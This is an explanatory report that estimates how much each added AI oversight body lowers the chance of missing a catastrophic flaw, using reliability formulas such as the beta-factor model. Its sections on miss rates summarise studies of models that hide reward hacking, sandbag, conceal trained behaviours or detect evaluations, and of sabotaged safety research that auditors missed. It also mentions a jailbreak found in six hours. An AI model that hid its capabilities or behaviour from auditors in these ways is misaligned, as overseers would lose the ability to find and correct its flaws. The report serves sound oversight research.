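# How Much Each Added AI Oversight Body Cuts the Chance of a Missed Catastrophic Risk

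## The four oversight bodies and what counts as a miss

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models and the products that run on them. Four kinds of *oversight body* examine these systems for catastrophic risk: the developer's own staff, third-party evaluators, government safety institutes and regulators. Catastrophic risk means the possibility that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out a large cyberattack or escapes its operators' control. Any of these bodies can overlook a dangerous flaw, and the practical question is how much each additional body lowers the chance that all of them miss it.

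Reliability engineers have an established method for calculating the chance that a machine part and all its backups fail, and the same arithmetic applies to organisations. If the oversight bodies' failures are unrelated, the chance that all of them fail shrinks quickly as their number grows. It shrinks much less if some failures have a shared cause. Engineers call the proportion of failures with a shared cause the beta factor. The calculations use an example of four bodies that each miss 20% of catastrophic flaws. The 20% is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not a measurement.

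### Who examines frontier AI systems, and with what power

The developer does most of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations across 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and classes 68% of them as internal. A written policy called a frontier safety framework usually governs this internal review. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of frontier developers, internal teams typically test first what the model can do and then the safeguards. The Forum says that if the model crosses a capability threshold in the framework, the developer adds safeguards, tests whether they work and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer needs nobody's permission for any of this. It can also delay or cancel a release, though its framework may not require it to.

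*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores run from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Some of the weak spots bear directly on missed flaws. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, since their frameworks concentrate on familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal auditors. The frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for the most consequential steps, including a pause in development. The scores measure only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised, so a score of 18% can't be converted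 into a miss rate.

Third-party evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are outside research organisations that test models or inspect a developer's practices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that, until recently, they mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. METR conducted the first in March 2026. OpenAI signed agreements for further assessments in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each organisation's role. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether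 existing safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and a fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse models during training.

Evaluators work with the developer's permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products, and that developers who grant more access do so under individually negotiated contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. OpenAI, for instance, has a say in which staff some of its new assessors may speak to, according to Mother Jones (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). An evaluator that finds a problem can tell the developer and, if its contract allows, the public, but it cannot order anyone to act.

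Government safety institutes have state backing, but they too test models only with the developer's consent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its task is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem. AISI could not verify the final configuration, and OpenAI had no obligation to act on AISI's findings in any case, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out.

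The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It focuses on the national security risks of cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. CAISI reports that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so its staff can examine the underlying capabilities. All five major US developers take part voluntarily, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and CAISI has no permanent legal standing.

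Its position weakened during the year. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The government has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders trying to estimate how often it misses things can no longer compare what it found with what later came to light.

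Regulators, unlike the other bodies, can examine a system whether or not the developer agrees. The main example is the European Commission, whose AI Office has enforced the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most advanced models must address large-scale harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

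The Commission has only begun to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the requests are legally binding and that the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. In September the Commission was still building secure environments for these tests. At that point it had more legal power than the other outside bodies but probably less practice in finding flaws.

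American regulation is less extensive. In September 2026, AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House on internal evaluations, external audits and board oversight. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for developers that violate their own, although Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains unclear. Laws in Illinois and New York had not yet taken effect in December 2026.

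### Catastrophic flaws, misses and the two probabilities

A *catastrophic flaw* is a property of an AI system or its safeguards that could lead to mass harm if nobody notices it. Examples include a jailbreak that gives users expert help with a biological weapon and, in a model that runs critical infrastructure, a tendency to disable monitoring.

A body *misses* a flaw when it examines a system that has the flaw and does not identify it, whatever the reason. The staff may have run a poor test or no test in the relevant area, the developer may have withheld the part of the system containing the flaw, or the model may have behaved better because it detected the evaluation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that recent models do this. If the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards had still contained a catastrophic flaw, AISI would have missed it under this definition,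 even though it had no proper chance to look. A body that never examines the system does not count as missing the flaw; the system is instead counted as having one fewer body. Since testing by the institutes and evaluators depends on consent, some systems will have fewer than four bodies examining them.

Two symbols carry the rest of the calculation.

- **q**, the miss probability, is the chance that one body misses a catastrophic flaw, given that the flaw exists. In the running example q = 20%, so a body that examined 100 systems with one such flaw each would on average find 80 of the flaws and miss 20.
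- **P_n**, the joint miss probability, is the chance that all *n* bodies miss the same flaw, given that it exists. With one body, P_1 is just q. With all four in place, the relevant figure is P_4.

In the running example, P_4, the chance that all four bodies miss a flaw, must lie between zero and 20%, however their misses are related. It cannot exceed 20% because all four can miss a flaw only when the first body does, which happens 20% of the time. If the four always overlook the same flaws, P_4 equals 20% and three of the bodies add nothing. If there is no flaw that all four overlook, it is zero. Where P_4 falls within this range depends on how much the misses overlap.

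The definition of P_n treats the bodies as parallel checks, so one catch is enough, just as an alarm goes off if any of the smoke detectors in a room senses smoke. The order in which the bodies examine a risk does not affect P_n. Developer review usually comes before release and a regulator's inquiry may come long after it, but a late catch still counts if it comes before the harm.

Proponents of outside scrutiny also make roughly this argument. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots among the reasons to invite third parties. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outsiders could bring a greater diversity of approaches and expertise than a purely internal review. Both arguments assume that the added body sees some of what the others overlook. A further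 assumption is that no body becomes less careful because it expects another to catch what it misses. If adding a regulator made developers less careful, their q would rise and part of the gain would disappear.

### From a flaw that exists to a system that may have one

Every figure for q and P_n is conditional on the flaw existing. P_4 therefore does not give the chance that the next AI system to come out has a flaw that all four bodies missed. That requires one more input, the share of systems that have a catastrophic flaw in the first place:

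chance of a missed flaw per system = share of systems with the flaw × P_4

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 system in 50 has such a flaw and that P_4 is 2%. The chance that a given system has a flaw that all four bodies miss is then 2% × 2% = 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. Across 100 such systems, the chance of at least one missed flaw is about 3.9%, assuming that flaws and misses in one system are independent of those in the others.

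The 2% is the chance of a miss given that a system has a catastrophic flaw, while the 0.04% is the chance that any given system has such a flaw and it is missed. They differ by a factor of fifty, so it matters which one someone is quoting. The conditional figure is more useful for comparing oversight arrangements because the comparison doesn't depend on the share of frontier systems that have a catastrophic flaw, which nobody knows. If that share were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 50, the chance of a missed flaw per system would rise from 0.04% to 0.2%, but halving P_4 would still halve it.

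### Detection and what follows it

The calculation covers only detection. It counts a flaw as caught once one body identifies it, whether the developer then repairs the flaw, restricts the model or releases it anyway. If P_4 is again 2% and developers fail to remedy one in ten of the flaws that are caught, the chance that an existing flaw stays in place is 2% + 98% × 10% = 11.8%, almost six times the chance that all four bodies miss it. Even if more oversight bodies reduced P_4 to zero, the figure would still be 10%.

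*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center, offers some evidence on what companies do with outsiders' findings. It covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own frameworks, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They searched the public record for responses, counting only specific and proportionate mitigations, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed.

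The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented form, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% is the share of findings with no public evidence that the developer responded to them. A developer that repaired a flaw quietly, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded, and companies may have good reasons not to disclose the details of a security weakness. The share of findings that companies ignored may therefore be lower. The Belfer Center study does show that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a catch led to a repair. Its numbers cannot be used to estimate q, because the researchers started from what evaluators had found, and a flaw that every evaluator missed would not appear in their 449 reports.

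## How often one body misses, and what four miss if they fail independently

Nobody has measured how often a real oversight body misses a catastrophic flaw. That would require a complete list of the flaws in frontier systems, including those nobody found. Researchers instead plant flaws so that they can count the misses. They train a model to misbehave in some hidden way, or sabotage a piece of research, and ask auditors who don't know the answer to work out what is wrong.

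### Miss rates in experiments with planted flaws

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking (earning high scores in ways its developers did not intend) and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model without inside knowledge found the objective.

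One of the four teams missed the flaw, which gives an estimate of 25% for q, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 81%. If each team had an 81% chance of missing, at most one of the four would miss about 2.5% of the time. The interval also treats the teams as separate trials, although they all examined the same model. The experiment included only one flaw, and all four teams or none might have missed a different one.

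*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which a blue team of three or four people had to pick out the models that were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do during an evaluation. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI prepared five models for a practice game and five for the final, with two sandbaggers in each set. For the final, the red team trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model and gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as using many double negatives, to attract suspicion.

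The blue team first had 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models. It caught one sandbagger, flagged all three sound models, and concluded that only Cedar, the second sandbagger, was fit for release. It then had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. This time it caught Cedar, because a single worked example made the model's scores jump, but it no longer suspected the sandbagger it had caught earlier. So it missed one of the two flawed models in each phase, as it had in the practice game. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

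AuditBench includes far more trials, but its auditor is an AI system. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. An investigator built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator missed the behaviour in 64.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which gave the model a wide range of text fragments to complete, cut this to 42%. How the researchers trained the models mattered about as much. Averaged across tools, the miss rate was 49% for the easiest group of models and 78% for the hardest.

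The miss rates behind these averages vary widely between flaws. Using chat alone, the investigator missed a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 4 of 64 runs (6%) and its habit of deferring to mistaken users in 47 of 64 (73%). Any single value of q therefore averages over flaws that are easy to find and flaws that are hard to find.

Human auditors also missed most of the planted flaws in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). A researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions whose main conclusions were wrong. The sabotage ranged from bugs in the code to badly chosen experiments. Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits of the resulting records, with 90 minutes of working time per audit, AI assistance and as much computing power as they wanted. An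 evaluator working inside a company might audit the developer's own safety research in a similar way.

The sabotaged records contained 33 planted problems, and the auditors had 155 chances to identify one. They missed 114 times (74%), gave a partial diagnosis 14 times and a full one 27 times. Auditors who found one problem could still miss others in the same record. In one record, four of five auditors fully diagnosed a serious problem and the fifth partially diagnosed it, but none noticed either of two other serious problems.

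An auditor can always miss fewer problems by raising more alarms. Shenoy and colleagues also asked each auditor for the probability that a record was sabotaged. When a probability of 54% or more counted as an alarm, the auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged records and 31% of the honest ones. When the threshold was lowered to 30%, they flagged 82% of the sabotaged records and 73% of the honest ones. That is a miss rate of 18%, close to the 20% in the running example. A regulator that rejected every system would have a q of zero but would be useless, so q means little unless the false-alarm rate is also acceptable.

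### Why planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones

Auditors in an experiment know that there may be something to find, and Shenoy and colleagues told theirs that half of the records contained sabotage. A safety institute testing a new model doesn't know whether it has a catastrophic flaw, and if such flaws are rare, its staff will mostly examine models without one. The grading was also generous. The AuditBench investigator had ten guesses and the human auditors had five, and a correct guess counted even if the auditor had little confidence in it. A real evaluator that gave a developer ten conflicting diagnoses would be much less useful than such a score suggests.

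Planting a flaw can also leave traces. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internals, while a flaw that emerged throughout training might be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues similarly suspect that their sandbagging models' hidden abilities were easier to draw out than those of a model that hid them for its own reasons.

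In other respects the experiments are harder than reality. Nobody is trying to hide most real flaws, but the red team in the sandbagging game chose its tests to frustrate the blue team, and the saboteur in Shenoy and colleagues' study knew the honest result before falsifying it. A model that decides for itself to underperform may also have to reason about it, and auditors could read that reasoning. Taylor and colleagues' models were directly trained to underperform and did so without reasoning about it, which removed that evidence. Auditors also had little time, with 90 minutes per record in one study and 240 person-hours for five models in the other.

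The auditors may also be weaker than a well-equipped body. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and more capable models do better at the sabotage task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the planted problems, averaged over the problems, against 17% for the human auditors, though the difference could be due to chance because its 95% interval narrowly includes zero. An oversight body can also assign several people to a job, but when Shenoy and colleagues pooled the three to six human audits of each record, 16 of the 33 problems (48%) were still missed by everyone.

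These biases run in both directions and nobody knows their size, so the experiments can't determine q. The experiments suggest that 20% is on the optimistic side. The running example still uses 20% as an illustration, and the results for 5% and 50% show how much the answer depends on q.

### The product rule

If 10,000 systems each have one catastrophic flaw and the developer misses 20% of the flaws, 2,000 remain. If the evaluator's misses are independent of the developer's, it misses 20% of those 2,000, as it would of any other batch, and 400 remain. The institute misses 80 of the 400, and the regulator misses 16 of the 80. All four bodies therefore miss the same 16 flaws out of 10,000, so P_4 is 0.16%.

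For any two bodies,

P_2 = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses, given that the first has missed

This holds whether or not the misses are related. Independence enters only in the second factor, which it allows one to replace with plain q. That gives P_2 = q × q, and repeating the step for each further body gives the product rule:

P_n = qⁿ

| Bodies | Joint miss probability (P_n) | Flaws missed in 10,000 | Cut from the last body added |
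|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2,000 | – |
| 2 | 4% | 400 | 16 percentage points |
| 3 | 0.8% | 80 | 3.2 percentage points |
| 4 | 0.16% | 16 | 0.64 percentage points |

Each added body divides the joint miss probability by five, but the absolute cut shrinks because each body can catch only what all the earlier ones missed. A fourth body removes 80% of the remaining misses, or 0.64 percentage points, so its supporters and opponents can each cite an accurate figure in their favor.

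Whether an extra body is worth its cost depends on the absolute reduction in missed flaws and on how bad the harm would be. If 1 system in 50 has a catastrophic flaw, as in the earlier illustration, the second body prevents a missed flaw in about 1 system in 310 and the fourth in about 1 in 7,800. Even the fourth body's smaller reduction could be worth a great deal if the harm were an engineered pandemic.

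Other values of q give very different results. The last column uses the 74% miss rate of the individual human auditors.

| Bodies | q = 5% | q = 50% | q = 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 74% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 25% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 12.5% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 6.25% | 30% |

With four bodies, the tenfold gap between a q of 5% and a q of 50% becomes a 10,000-fold gap in P_4. A modest error in q also grows. If the true figure is 30% instead of 20%, P_4 is 0.81%, about five times the baseline. To match or beat four independent bodies with a q of 20%, we would need ten with a q of 50% or 22 with a q of 74%.

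### Bodies that are not equally good

Real oversight bodies won't all have the same miss probability, but if they fail independently, their probabilities still multiply. As the engineer Eberhardt Rechtin explains in *Rechtin on Ultraquality*, if one unit fails with probability x and another independently fails with probability y, both fail with probability xy.

Suppose the developer misses 20% of catastrophic flaws, the evaluator and the institute 30% each, and the regulator 50%. These figures are again assumptions, reflecting the developer's fuller access to its own system, the other testers' dependence on what the developer lets them see, and the regulator's lack of practice. If the bodies fail independently, the chance that all of them miss a flaw falls from 20% with the developer alone to 6% when the evaluator is added, 1.8% with the institute and 0.9% with the regulator. That final figure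 is more than five times the baseline's 0.16%, even though the developer still misses only 20%.

The combined miss rate is 0.9% in whatever order the bodies are added, but the reduction credited to each body depends on the order. The table starts from no oversight, a 100% miss rate, and adds the bodies in one order and then in reverse.

| Body | q | P_n after this body, developer first | Cut (points) | P_n after this body, regulator first | Cut (points) |
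|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20% | 20% | 80 | 0.9% | 3.6 |
| Evaluator | 30% | 6% | 14 | 4.5% | 10.5 |
| Institute | 30% | 1.8% | 4.2 | 15% | 35 |
| Regulator | 50% | 0.9% | 0.9 | 50% | 50 |

The regulator appears to contribute 0.9 percentage points if it comes last and 50 if it comes first, even though it does exactly the same work. Counting how many flaws each body found first therefore favours whichever body looks first, which in practice is the developer. A low count does not show that a later body is poor at finding flaws.

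Removing one body and keeping the rest gives a fairer comparison. Without the regulator, the joint miss probability doubles from 0.9% to 1.8%. It rises to 3% without the evaluator or without the institute, and to 4.5% without the developer's own review. The regulator halves the remaining risk even though it misses half of all flaws, as long as its misses are independent of the others'.

### The argument for stacking checks

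In 1969 Martin Landau, of the City University of New York, made the case for overlapping checks in government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He argued that duplication between agencies, which public administrators tended to regard as waste, could make government more reliable. He gave the example of an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could make up for it with other features of the aircraft.

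Landau relied on John von Neumann's proof that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. He wrote that adding parts one at a time yields "geometric increases in reliability", as quoted in *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk. The product rule has this form, since each added body cuts the probability that all of them miss by a factor of five.

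Landau also gave a reason for overlap that does not depend on the arithmetic. He wrote that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). Likewise, if only the developer examines an AI model, a missed flaw looks the same as no flaw until it does harm.

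Applied to AI oversight, the numerical argument needs four premises.

No single body can get its miss probability low enough alone. To match the baseline result of four bodies, it would have to catch 9,984 of every 10,000 flaws, and no catch rate in the experiments with planted flaws comes near that.

Like the definition of P_n, the argument also assumes that one catch is enough. When every step must succeed, adding steps makes failure more likely. Acquisition Talk points out that 100 steps that each work 99% of the time will all work only 36.6% of the time. One catch is enough only if someone takes a lone warning seriously. Suppose the developer acts only when at least two of the four bodies report the flaw. The chance that fewer than two find it is 2.72%, 17 times the baseline.

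People might wait for a second warning because each added body makes a false alarm more likely, just as it makes a miss by every body less likely. If each of four independent bodies wrongly flags 10% of sound systems, 34% of sound systems will receive at least one false alarm. At the 31% false-alarm rate of Shenoy and colleagues' auditors, the figure is 77%. A developer that receives a warning about three-quarters of its sound systems will probably start to discount warnings, and then a lone correct one may have no effect.

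The calculation also assumes that adding a body doesn't change how the existing ones behave. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticises earlier work for taking agencies' behaviour as given, and models agencies that choose how much effort to make. Under the product rule, three bodies with a q of 20% have a joint miss probability of 0.8%. If adding a fourth makes them all less careful and q rises to 30%, the joint miss probability is 0.81%, so the fourth body brings no benefit. A smaller rise in q would reduce the benefit but not eliminate it.

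The last premise is that the bodies fail independently, and the whole numerical result depends on it. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten alignment techniques (methods of making AI systems behave safely) that each fail 10% of the time. If disaster requires all ten to fail and the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, the chance is 10%, and nine of the ten techniques add nothing. In the running example, the chance that all four bodies miss a risk is 0.16% if their failures are independent and 20% if they are perfectly correlated.

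Dung and Mai then compare seven real techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable variation. They leave out safety evaluations and governance, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from the seven techniques. That difference is some reason to hope that an oversight body will catch problems a training method leaves behind. It is much weaker evidence that two oversight bodies that test and inspect the same model will each catch what the other overlooks.

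### What independence demands

Four organisations with separate staff and budgets can still have correlated misses. The product rule assumes independence, which means the chance that the evaluator misses a flaw must be exactly 20% even when the developer has missed it. The same must hold for the institute when the developer and the evaluator have both missed the flaw, and for the regulator when all three have.

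Even in machines, duplicate components seldom fail independently, for instance because the same external loads act on both (Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004). NASA's *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* makes the same point about backup systems. Oversight bodies may likewise depend on the same documents from the developer, and a flaw that one competent review misses is probably harder to find than most.

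Shenoy and colleagues' data allow a rough check of the product rule. Their auditors missed a planted problem 74% of the time, and three to six of them examined each record. If their misses had been independent, the share of problems missed by every auditor would have been between 16% (with six audits per record) and 41% (with three). The actual share was 48%. The auditors worked separately, but they had the same instructions and the same two AI-written reports on each record, and some of the sabotage was harder to spot.

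Even a moderate departure from independence matters. Suppose every body still misses 20% of flaws overall, but each later one misses half of the flaws that all the earlier ones missed. The chance that every body misses a flaw then falls from 20% with one body to 10% with two, 5% with three and 2.5% with four. Four bodies therefore cut the miss rate of the developer alone by a factor of 8, compared with 125 if their misses were independent.

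## The beta factor and the floor it puts under the miss probability

The product rule does not hold when a single circumstance makes several bodies miss the same flaw. Engineers call such a circumstance a *common cause*. In a system with many backups, even a rare common cause can account for most of the failures.

Zio, in *Dependent Failures*, illustrates this with components that each fail 20% of the time, like the oversight bodies in the running example. If 14 of them work in parallel and fail independently, the chance that all 14 fail is 0.2¹⁴, or about 1.6 in ten billion. Zio then connects them all to one power supply that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. The chance of total failure is now at least 1 in 100,000, about 60,000 times what the product rule gives. From the eighth component on, the power supply causes most of the remaining failures, and adding more components makes almost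 no difference.

### What counts as a common cause

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common cause failures as failures of several components from shared root causes. If analysts know the mechanism and its probability, as with Zio's power supply, they can model it as a separate event. They use a general common-cause figure for mechanisms they haven't modelled individually. In AI oversight, the general figure has to cover nearly all mechanisms, since nobody has a probability for any particular shared cause.

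Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* divides a shared cause into two parts. The root cause explains why a component failed, and the coupling factor explains why others failed with it. Two pressure sensors may both fail to detect high pressure because solids have plugged their shared pipe connection, or because someone calibrated both wrongly. In AI oversight, the root cause might be that a model recognises tests and behaves well during them. The coupling factor would be that all four bodies judge the model by its behaviour in tests. A body that also examined the model's internal workings might avoid this shared failure.

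The failures need not happen at the same time. Rausand gives the example of several gas detectors in a damp room. The humidity makes each more likely to fail, but a long time may pass between failures. Similarly, a shared cause could lead a developer's review and a regulator's inquiry a year later to miss the same flaw.

Engineers distinguish common causes from cascades, in which one component's failure causes another's. If a regulator skipped a test because an evaluator had reported no problem, the evaluator's miss would cause the regulator's. That would also raise the joint miss probability, but the beta-factor model doesn't cover it.

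### Fleming's model

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1975, used a rule of thumb for shared causes. Zio explains that if failures are positively related, the chance that all the components fail lies between the product-rule figure and the failure probability of the most reliable component. The study took the geometric mean of these limits. For four bodies that each miss 20% of flaws, the limits are 0.16% and 20%, and the geometric mean is 1.8%.

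Zio notes that this method has no proven theoretical foundation. The method also implies that adding components always helps. In the running example, each added body would divide the joint miss probability by about 2.2, no matter how many bodies there already were. Zio's power supply example shows why this can't be true in general.

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model for reactor safety systems in the same year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), which Fleming co-wrote, describes it as the first model applied to common causes in practical risk studies. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* calls it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries.

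Fleming's model divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those from a common cause, which makes every component in the group fail. The *beta factor* (β) is the share of its failures that come from a common cause. In oversight, a β of 0.1 means that one in ten of a body's misses has a cause that makes all the bodies miss. Rausand and Lundteigen also describe β as a conditional probability. If the developer has missed a flaw, β is the chance that a common cause was responsible, so that the other three bodies miss it too.

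Rausand attributes the model's popularity partly to its having only one parameter beyond the failure probability. Engineers set that parameter from expert judgement, checklists or failure records. They have used the model for people as well as equipment. Zio lists human interactions among its applications, and another NRC report discusses models of this type in connection with errors by reactor operators. These uses are a precedent for applying the model to organisations, but they don't show that its assumptions fit them.

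### The formula, step by step

If 10,000 systems have one catastrophic flaw each and every oversight body has a miss probability (q) of 20%, each body misses 2,000 of the flaws. With a β of 0.1, one-tenth of those misses, or 200, come from the common cause. The common cause affects all the bodies at once, so they all miss the same 200 flaws, and the common-cause probability (c) is 200 in 10,000, or 2%.

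The common cause does not affect the other 9,800 flaws. Each body misses 1,800 of these, which brings its total to 2,000, so its chance of missing any one of the 9,800 is 1,800 / 9,800, or 18.4%. This probability, s, is slightly below q because the common cause accounts for some of the body's misses.

Among the 9,800 flaws, the bodies miss independently and the product rule applies:

- The developer misses 1,800 of the 9,800. With the 200 from the common cause, that makes 2,000, or 20%.
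- The evaluator misses 18.4% of those 1,800, which leaves about 331. With the 200, that makes 531, or 5.31%.
- The institute leaves about 61 of the 331. The total is 261, or 2.61%.
- The regulator leaves about 11 of the 61. The total is 211, or 2.11%.

The evaluator, the institute and the regulator reduce the 1,800 to 11, but they catch none of the 200.

For any values of q and β, the calculation has three steps. The common-cause probability is

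c = βq

A body misses a flaw either because the common cause strikes or because it doesn't and the body misses the flaw on its own. So q = c + (1 − c)s, and rearranging gives

s = (q − c) / (1 − c)

All *n* bodies miss a flaw if the common cause strikes, or if it doesn't and each of them misses independently:

**P_n = c + (1 − c)sⁿ**

The formula gives the expected results at both extremes of β. When β is 0, c is 0 and s equals q, so the formula becomes the product rule, qⁿ. When β is 1, c equals q and s is 0. The bodies then miss exactly the same flaws, and P_n stays at q however many bodies there are.

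Engineers often use a shorter version:

P_n ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Rausand and Lundteigen's formulas for redundant safety equipment have this form, with one term for the common cause and another for independent failures. The short version spreads each body's 1,800 independent misses over all 10,000 systems, although they can only occur in the 9,800 that the common cause doesn't affect, so it slightly understates how often those misses coincide. In the example, it gives 2.10% instead of 2.11%. The error is negligible for a component that fails once in a thousand attempts, but it grows with q. For four bodies with a q of 50% and a β of 0.3, the short version gives 16.5% instead of 17.4%. Miss rates in the experiments with planted flaws were often above 50%, so the full formula is safer for oversight bodies.

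### Results for one to four bodies

The table gives the joint miss probability when every body misses 20% of flaws. The values of β are illustrative, like the 20%.

| β | 1 body | 2 bodies | 3 bodies | 4 bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 4.13% | 0.98% | 0.35% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 5.31% | 2.61% | 2.11% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 8.09% | 6.31% | 6.05% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 11.1% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

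As the number of bodies grows, the term (1 − c)sⁿ shrinks towards zero and only c remains. The joint miss probability therefore has a *floor* of βq, which adding more bodies of the same kind cannot lower. The floor is 2% at a β of 0.1 and 6% at a β of 0.3. With four bodies, the joint miss probability is already within about 0.1 percentage points of the floor in both cases.

A single body misses a share q of the flaws, and the floor is βq, so adding bodies can cut the miss probability by at most a factor of 1/β, whatever the value of q. If one-tenth of misses come from the common cause, adding bodies can cut the miss probability at most tenfold, whether each body misses 5% of flaws or 50%.

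The next table compares that limit with the joint miss probability of four bodies, P_4. Its last column gives the equivalent number of independent bodies, ln P_4 / ln q, which is how many bodies with the same q would have the same joint miss probability if they missed independently. At a β of 0.1, for instance, this is ln 0.0211 / ln 0.2 = 2.4.

| β | Largest possible cut (1/β) | Cut from one body to four | Cut from the fourth body | Fourth body, in percentage points | Equivalent independent bodies |
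|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 125-fold | 5-fold | 0.64 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 100-fold | 56-fold | 2.8-fold | 0.62 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 10-fold | 9.5-fold | 1.23-fold | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.04-fold | 0.26 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold | 1.01-fold | 0.11 | 1.4 |

Even a β of 0.01, meaning that one miss in a hundred comes from the common cause, more than doubles the joint miss probability, from 0.16% to 0.35%. The common cause accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that 0.35%. Its share is more than half because all four bodies rarely miss the same risk independently.

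At a β of 0.1, four bodies reduce the joint miss probability as much as 2.4 independent ones would. Adding more hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would only match 2.43. At a β of 0.5, the second body provides most of the possible reduction, and the third and fourth together lower the joint miss probability by about one percentage point.

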